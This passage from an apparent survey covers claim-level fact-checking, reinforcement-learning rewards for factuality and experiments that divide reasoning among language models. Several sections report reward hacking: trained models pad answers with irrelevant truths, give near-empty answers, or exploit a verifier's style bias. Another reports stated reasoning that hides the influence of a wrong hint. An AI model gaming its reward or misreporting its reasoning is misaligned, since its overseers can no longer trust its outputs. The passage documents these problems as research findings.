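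Models were sometimes misled even by passages they could identify as inapplicable. When asked separately, OLMo-2-13B judged many of the passages inapplicable, but it still chose the suggested wrong answer for 62% of the questions that came with them. The other models did so for between 7% and 19%. A verifier that receives "John Smith supports government regulations" together with his views on healthcare is in a worse position, because the claim no longer contains the detail that would show that the evidence is irrelevant.

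### Sentences with more than one reading

Sometimes the original text lacks the context needed to settle what a claim means. One answer in the Bing Chat data listed "The announcement of the winning project by Ryo Taniguchi on 28 February 2018." This could mean that Taniguchi announced the winner, or that somebody else announced that Taniguchi's project had won, and the two claims may have different verdicts. A splitter that must return a claim has to pick one reading, so the verifier may correctly judge a claim the writer never meant.

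Claimify handles ambiguity in a separate step. A language model looks for words with an unclear reference and sentences whose grammar allows several meanings. It then decides whether readers who saw the question and the surrounding text would probably agree on one interpretation. If so, it rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit. Otherwise, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts no claims from it.

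This avoids false precision but leaves gaps, since Claimify drops the whole sentence even if part of it is clear. More generally, Metropolitansky and Larson found that splitting methods differ in how much they capture and how faithfully they capture it:

| Splitting method | Claims that follow from the source text | Checkable information covered by the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
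| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore's claims were almost always faithful to the text, but they left out nearly half of the checkable information. DnD covered the most, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the text. GPT-4o judged both faithfulness and coverage, though the researchers agreed with nearly all of the judgments they reviewed by hand.

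The sentence about Taniguchi is ambiguous even when the text is read whole. A reader who sees the original wording can report that it is unclear, but splitting the text can hide the ambiguity, because a verifier who receives only one of the two readings has no reason to suspect another.

### What a text leaves out

A list of the facts in a text cannot include a fact the text omits. Min and colleagues illustrate this with a biography of Mary I. Its first sentence states that she was queen from July 1553 until her death. Its last sentence ends with her declared illegitimate and her half-brother Edward VI as king, and the biography omits her return to the succession.

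A careful reader can notice this gap without knowing any history, because the first and last sentences do not fit together. A verifier who checks one fact at a time never compares them. Even reading the whole biography would not reveal other omissions, such as an important event that no sentence hints at.

Samarinas, Krubner and colleagues present ICAT in *Beyond Factual Accuracy*, a method that addresses omission by scoring coverage as well as truth. ICAT splits a text into atomic claims and verifies them as usual, but also matches them with the aspects of the subject that a good answer should cover. For Mary I, those aspects might include her return to the succession. Checking for omissions then becomes a set of small questions again, but only after a person or model has decided what a good answer should cover, which requires knowledge of the subject as a whole. The three versions of ICAT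 make different assumptions about whether a list of these aspects is available.

### Training a model to score well

A measure that ignores omission and relevance may still be useful for comparing ordinary answers. It becomes riskier when developers reward a model for scoring well on it, because training then favours any answer that raises the score, including less useful ones.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta trained models by reinforcement learning with VeriScore as part of the reward. They found that optimising for precision alone, the share of statements that are supported, could lead to much shorter and less detailed answers. The F1@*K* score was meant to prevent this.

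Rewarding a model for the number of true statements it makes creates a different loophole. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that few details about his work were available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was accurate and detailed but had little to do with Wildes.

Their eventual reward combined three parts. If an answer contains *T* statements and the checker finds *F* of them supported, the reward is

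*F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μ*·*q*,

where *q* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards precision, the second detail, and the third relevance and general quality. The weights *λ* and *μ* determine how much the last two count.

They trained Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

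| Parts of the reward | Precision | Supported statements per answer | Unsupported statements per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
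| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In the second row, where the reward was for precision alone, the model wrote fewer statements in total but more supported ones, which does not fit the simple account that models write fewer facts. The formula may partly explain this, because the added 1 in *T* + 1 already keeps the reward low for very short answers. An answer with a single true statement earns only 0.5, while one with nine true statements earns 0.9.

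The model's answers still became less helpful. Adding the reward for detail further improved precision and the number of supported facts, but the win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, fell to 36.9%. Anyone who looked only at the two factual measures would have chosen the model with the lowest win rate. When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues examined these answers, they found more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question.

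The relevance term fixed most of this and lowered precision by less than two points. With the high weight on detail, however, the win rate fell below 50% again. At that weight, doubling the number of supported statements raised the reward by up to about 0.07, not far below the 0.1 for writing a better answer than the reference model. All of these figures come from automated judges. The researchers used different models for training and evaluation, but no people checked the results.

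Whether answers become longer or shorter depends largely on the reward. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training raised accuracy but consistently reduced the number of claims per answer. Huang and Chen got longer answers with their F1@100 score, which favours answers with up to 100 statements. When asked for as much detail as possible, a small Gemma model went from 67 to 135 claims per answer, while its precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%. Most of its improvement in F1 therefore came from writing more.

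### Rewarding the answer as a whole

Another remedy is to check the answer as a whole during training instead of splitting it into claims. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave a model a reward of 1 if a verifier found no contradiction between its complete answer and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. A single contradicted statement therefore lost the entire reward. Because the verifier read the answer and documents only once, checking was two to four times faster than with VeriScore.

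They compared this reward with VeriScore on Qwen3-8B. The error rate is the average share of unsupported claims in two sets of long answers. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to general requests.

| Training | Error rate | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7% |
| Claim-level reward (VeriScore) | 40.6% | 42.2% |
| All-or-nothing reward on the whole answer | 37.5% | 53.9% |

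Both rewards greatly reduced errors, but the claim-level one also made the answers less helpful. The model trained on it sometimes added irrelevant truths or fell back on broad statements that were trivially true. With the whole-answer reward, the model mostly stopped making the claims it got wrong. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

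The two rewards differed in more than whether the verifier read the answer whole, so that difference alone may not explain the result. When Chen, Asai and colleagues had the verifier rate the whole answer from 0 to 10, the model learned to exploit the verifier's bias toward certain styles. The model still became less helpful when they turned VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward with a pass mark of 50%. They concluded that the reward had to be both all-or-nothing and based on the whole answer. They did not report a version that split the answer and required every claim to pass, which would have shown whether splitting did any harm.

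The whole-answer reward has its own loophole, because an answer that says almost nothing contains nothing to contradict. Training normally includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. When this penalty was too weak, the model earned the reward with brief, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. The reward by itself did not favour informative answers, so getting them depended on keeping the model close to its original behaviour.

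Developers have continued to add terms for qualities that a factual score misses. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts with a reward for answers people would prefer and a penalty for excessive length. One baseline in *Only Say What You Know* (2026) adds terms for detail and relevance to VeriScore's precision to discourage very short answers.

*Factuality on Demand* (2026) instead lets the user choose how much information to give up for greater accuracy. After training, a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters produced more factual answers when given a higher target. Instructing the untrained model to include only facts it was confident about did not reliably help.

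## Reasoning tasks divided among models instead of people

If Ought's experiments struggled because people work slowly and judge inconsistently, language models should do better at the same kind of task. To test this, researchers have to replace the human workers with models but keep problems that need several steps of reasoning. The most useful experiments also give the same model the whole problem undivided, a comparison that Relay lacked.

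### Arithmetic with GPT-3

The research group EleutherAI tried this with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In one test, GPT-3 evaluated nested expressions such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9, either directly or by rewriting the expression after each operation. All the steps stayed in one context (the text a model reads at one time), so each step could use the earlier ones.

A second test came closer to factored cognition. It defined functions in terms of earlier ones, for example *g*(*x*) = 2*f*(*x* + 1) + 5*f*(*x* − 3). One call to GPT-3 listed the values needed to evaluate a function, further calls computed those values, and another combined them.

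| Depth | Nested, in steps | Nested, direct | Functions, separate calls | Functions, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.4% | 15.4% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Dividing the work helped in both tests, but accuracy fell quickly as depth increased because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. Extra computation alone does not explain the gain, since GPT-3's scores fell slightly when EleutherAI padded the direct prompts with spaces to give it as much processing as in the stepwise version. The function test may understate what GPT-3 could do, because some worked examples in the prompt contain mistakes. One states that *f*(5) = 5 but then calculates with the correct value, 44.

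People had supplied the procedure in both tests, and a short program could have checked every step. GPT-3 did much worse on word problems from the MathQA dataset. It scored at most 22.5% on these five-option questions, where guessing scores 20%. EleutherAI suspected that the worked solutions in its prompts left out the hard part, deciding what to calculate.

### Splits designed by people who had the answers

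Ought returned to dividing questions in 2023, this time with models as workers and its own developers designing the splits. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes the method. The developers ran a simple split on research papers for which they already had correct answers, looked for the step that had failed, divided or changed it, and tried again. The main worker was text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model descended from GPT-3.

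One task was to find out whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, what it was. These are the results on papers the developers had set aside for testing:

| Method | Detecting a placebo (48 cases) | Describing it (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Read only the most relevant paragraph | 71% | 25% |
| Put the paper in one prompt | 69% | 30% |
| Final split | 98% | 65% |
| Keyword rules, no language model | 94% | 10% |

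The final split beat the single prompt by a wide margin on both questions. Part of it imitated how an expert reasons, by identifying the groups in the trial, describing each one and asking whether any had received a placebo, but this part contributed almost nothing to detection. The improvement came from asking the model about each paragraph separately and combining the answers, so the developers had mainly divided the reading. A list of keywords did nearly as well at detection.

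Choosing the right passages was also the bottleneck when the model had to report how well participants had kept to their treatment. The original system was right in 53% of cases. It wrongly answered "not mentioned" 51 times, each time because it had chosen a paragraph that lacked the information. Giving the same answering step passages known to be right raised accuracy to 77%, above the 70% achieved by the developers' best way of dividing the task.

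Paragraphs could also lose their meaning when the model read them alone. Reppert and colleagues tried adding the missing context in brackets. This raised accuracy from 55% to 65% at identifying a paper's experiments but lowered it from 61% to 54% on the question about treatment, where the additions were mostly noise.

The best method also worked outside medical trials, raising accuracy on questions about language-processing papers from 38% to 69%. Part of that gain came from showing the model examples of good answers, which has little to do with dividing the task. More importantly, people who knew the right answers had improved the method over many rounds. Mosaic's participants had no such answers to check their splits against.

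Even when models answered every subquestion correctly, they got the overall question wrong about 40% of the time, according to a 2022 finding by Press and colleagues that Reppert and colleagues cite.

### The price of separate contexts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a 2023 Anthropic study by Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, provides the clearest early measurement of how much a limited view hurts performance. The researchers tested a relative of the chatbot Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets. One example is whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model splits this into smaller questions about what kind of dog he is, how big such dogs are and how big a pouch is.

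In one version, the model wrote and answered the subquestions in a single context. In another, called factored decomposition, it answered each subquestion in a new context without the original question, then used the results to answer that question. The model wrote the subquestions itself, but its prompt contained 14 worked examples that the researchers had revised to prevent common mistakes.

The study mainly examined faithfulness, meaning how well a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. In one test, mistakes were inserted into the stated steps, which should often change the answer if the model relies on those steps. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. A model that follows the suggestion without mentioning it gives an unfaithful account of its reasoning.

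| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by an inserted mistake | Points lost after a wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no examples | 72.8% | – | 34.1 |
| Direct answer, with examples | 79.7% | – | 16.6 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 |
| Subquestions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 |
| Subquestions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 |

Splitting the question reduced accuracy by only 0.4 points, while answering the parts in separate contexts reduced it by another 3.8. This second drop appeared in all four datasets and came closest to isolating the effect of the restriction that factored cognition depends on. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense without the original question. When such a subquestion went unanswered, the model might repeat it instead of rewriting it.

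In the faithfulness tests, most of the increased sensitivity to mistakes already appeared when the subquestions shared one context, so it came mainly from the question-and-answer format. The protection against wrong hints came from answering the subquestions in separate contexts. With a wrong hint, factored decomposition was right 72.6% of the time and ordinary step-by-step reasoning 64.7%, although step-by-step reasoning is usually more accurate. A worker who can't see the original question can't be swayed by a misleading suggestion in it, though they may also miss something useful.

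This matters for supervision, because a human who checks a model's stated steps learns little if the model didn't use them. But the restriction was partial, because the model that wrote the subquestions and the one that combined the answers both saw the original question, including any hint.

### A million moves with a known procedure

If one wrong step can spoil a result, a system with many steps needs a way to correct errors. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built such a system for the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575.

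Each worker was a call to the small model GPT-4.1-mini and made one move. It received the current position, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle, and had to return the next move and the new position. Several workers independently answered the same step until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. The system threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong.

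Suppose a worker is right with probability *p*, all its errors are the same wrong move, and different workers err independently. If an answer needs a lead of *k* votes, the probability of getting all *s* moves right is

[1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ]⁻ˢ.

If workers made one error per 1,000 moves, assigning a single worker to each move would almost certainly lead to a mistake somewhere in the 20-disk puzzle. Requiring the chosen move to lead by two votes would give a 35% chance of a perfect solution, and requiring a lead of three votes would give a 99.9% chance. The actual run had no mistakes.

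In earlier work, leading models working alone usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks, at most 63 moves, and failed with more. Those models worked without a vote on each move, so comparing them with the divided system doesn't separate the benefit of division from the benefit of voting, though voting on individual moves is possible only if the task has been divided.

Using models as workers removed some of Ought's practical problems. At Mosaic's 90 seconds per turn, people would have needed about 79,000 hours to cast three votes on every move. The model also followed the same instructions at the last move as at the first, and its error rate stayed stable as the number of disks grew. When Meyerson and colleagues ran it twice on 10,000 sample moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. In the full run, however, errors were not completely independent. One move needed 18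 rounds of voting, and the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than expected. Discarding suspicious answers reduced the number of these double errors.

The task also avoided difficulties that would arise in an argument about a film. The right move depends only on the current position, so a worker doesn't need to know the history. Workers who agree give identical answers, which makes votes easy to count. Because the correct sequence is known, the researchers could estimate the error rate in advance and choose the number of votes accordingly. Ought had no comparable way to measure how often judges should find a particular quotation convincing.

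Meyerson and colleagues gave every worker the strategy to test how well models carry out a plan rather than whether they can find one. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with a system that also devises its own way to split the problem. They leave open whether some important problems have no suitable split, or have one that would take too much computation to find.

### When a team does worse than one agent

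Most tasks do not come with a complete strategy. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents, meaning models that can use tools over many steps, with four kinds of team. They used nine models and six sets of tasks, and gave teams and single agents the same total computing budget. The following success rates are averages across models for four of the six sets:

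| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team of peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | About 32% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | About 62% | 66.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

In financial analysis, team members could search different kinds of sources at the same time and then combine their findings. In the game Minecraft, each action changes what the player can do next. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe was trivial and every agent could already see the inventory. Agents that worked without communicating did worst on these tasks, at 17.0%.

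Working in teams nearly doubled the same models' score on one task but cut it by about half on another. This supports the explanation from task structure, because the models had the same ability and tools whether they worked alone or in teams. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tends to bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. If so, teams have less room to improve on a single agent as models get better. However, their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results, and the peer teams' small gain on office tasks is an exception to the 45% rule.

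Giving the team and the single agent equal budgets is fair when choosing which system to build, but too strict as a test of the factored cognition hypothesis, which sets no such limit. In the planning tasks, each team member had fewer turns than the single agent, and the team spent part of its budget on messages. A team with more computing time might have recovered some of the loss.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well when budgets are equal. Suppose *C* is everything a model has read, *M* is a message it writes from *C*, and *Y* is the correct answer. A result called the data processing inequality states that

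*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A message can leave out relevant information, but it can't contain more about the answer than the material behind it. With equal numbers of reasoning tokens, single agents matched or beat teams on questions that needed several linked facts.

A model may not make good use of everything it reads, and the inequality doesn't account for this. Tran and Kiela predict that teams can catch up when they can use more compute, or when a single agent has trouble using its context. A short message from a model that has read the text carefully may then be more useful than the very long text itself.

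Dividing a problem into subtasks can use far more tokens while barely changing accuracy. In *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025), a model solved 93.2% of a set of primary-school mathematics problems by ordinary step-by-step reasoning, using about 400 tokens per problem. When it planned subtasks and solved them in separate calls, it solved 92.3% and used about 2,440 tokens per problem. Each call also included the original question, so the experiment did not test how well division works with limited context.

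### Models that devise their own splits

Dividing a task among models has produced the strongest results on texts too long or too dense for a model to handle in one reading. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores such a text outside the model, in a programming environment. The main model at first receives only basic information, such as the text's length and a short sample. It writes code to search and cut up the text, and can send pieces to other models, which return their answers to the program. The main model therefore decides how to divide the work and can revise its plan as results come in.

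They also tested a version that could write code but not consult other models, which helps to separate the effect of programming from that of delegation. With GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini as the first layer of helpers, the scores were:

| Task | Whole text in one prompt | Code only | Code and one layer of helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about large code bases | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
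| Research across 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Classifying and counting entries | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| Finding matching pairs of entries | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

On the first two tasks, much of the text did not fit into GPT-5's context window, the most it can read at once. The low scores in the first column are therefore weak evidence about its reasoning. Code alone produced nearly all of the improvement on these tasks, because a program could find the relevant parts of the text.

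Helpers mattered more on the last two tasks, whose texts did fit. To count questions by subject, for instance, the system has to understand almost every line. The main model tended to rely on keywords when it had no helpers, but with them it could have every line read and use a program to do the counting. The factored cognition hypothesis predicts this kind of benefit, though both sets were small, with 50 and 20 items. Counting this way also resembles atomic fact-checking, since each line is a small question that a helper can answer by reading it.

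A harder test used problems with many interdependent parts, which were difficult because of the reasoning they required. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 alone with the same model in their system, first without hints and then with hints about how to divide each kind of problem.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Own split | Split with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
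| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| All | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

In mathematics and computer science, the system did far worse than the undivided model until people told it how to split the problems. A model can therefore solve the parts of a problem and still fail to find a good way to split it. The large gains in chess and logic are weaker evidence about the effect of division, because the system could also write programs, and Zhang and colleagues did not report a version without helpers on these problems.

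A model's ability affects how well it splits a task as well as how well it answers each part. Qwen3-Coder, an open model that made more programming errors than GPT-5, often did worse when its helpers could call further helpers. On the counting task, its score fell from 48.0 with one layer of helpers to 26.0 with two, while GPT-5's score hardly changed.

Training can improve a model's ability to divide tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples of a larger model dividing unrelated tasks, and its scores in their system rose by a median of 28%. Defenders of Ought's approach argued in 2018 that if every worker is the same model, developers need to teach a method only once. These results support that argument, at least for long texts.

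Designs from 2026 more closely match the limits Ought placed on people. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a model opens a new local context for each subproblem and passes only the answer back to the level above. It can read only its current context, much as a Mosaic participant saw only one workspace.

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes a version in which the main model gets at most 30 turns and can assign up to 100 subtasks to helpers, each with its own context and at most ten turns. The main model sees only the helpers' short replies, but it can also search the file itself, so it does not have to delegate the reasoning. The file is far too large for the main model's context window, whereas one person could easily read the passages used in Mosaic. Such a task is suited to showing that dividing the work lets a model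 handle more material. To measure how much dividing the work hurts performance, an experimenter would need texts that the same model can also read whole.

### Facts that nobody knows to share

In all these systems, somebody sees the main question and decides what to delegate. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tests groups of models without such a coordinator. It adapts a test from social psychology in which each group member gets some shared facts and one or more private ones. The shared facts favour a wrong choice, and the agents are not told that the others have different information.

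In one task, four agents must choose between a hill and two towns in an emergency. They all know that the towns have supplies or shelter and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails up the hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to the first town, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to the second town, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out both towns and leave the hill, which has a driveway as well as the blocked trails.

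Across 65 tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. The gap partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. For most, they required that GPT-4.1 usually succeed with all the facts and usually fail without the private ones. But this selection doesn't explain why discussion recovered so little of the lost accuracy.

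People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% after discussion and 73.3% with all the facts, so it was better than people at using complete information but worse at collecting it from a group. *Consilience* (2026), which proposes a way to control communication between such agents, cites a 2012 meta-analysis that found human groups spend much more time discussing facts everyone knows than facts only one member knows.

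Li and colleagues then tested whether the agents had failed to share the facts or failed to use them. When the system forced every agent to reveal all its information at the start, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. This was no longer divided reasoning, since every agent had all the facts, but it showed that the model could use them. In a separate test on three tasks, telling the agents to share all their information raised accuracy only to 46.7%.

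A simple procedure worked much better than that instruction. In each of two rounds, every agent shared one or two facts relevant to the decision and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents, who were not told which facts were missing, then summarised the evidence and voted. GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% on the 18 tasks this way, and two Gemini models rose from 17% and 4% to more than 70%.

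A model's score on whole problems was a poor predictor of how well copies of it would work together. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best without the procedure, at 67.1%, but GPT-5 with minimal reasoning fell 75 points short of its own score with complete information. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may ask better questions.

The procedure succeeded on tasks in which each agent had only a few facts, so the agents had little to choose from. An agent that has read a long text must choose what to share, as Ought's experts did with their quotations.
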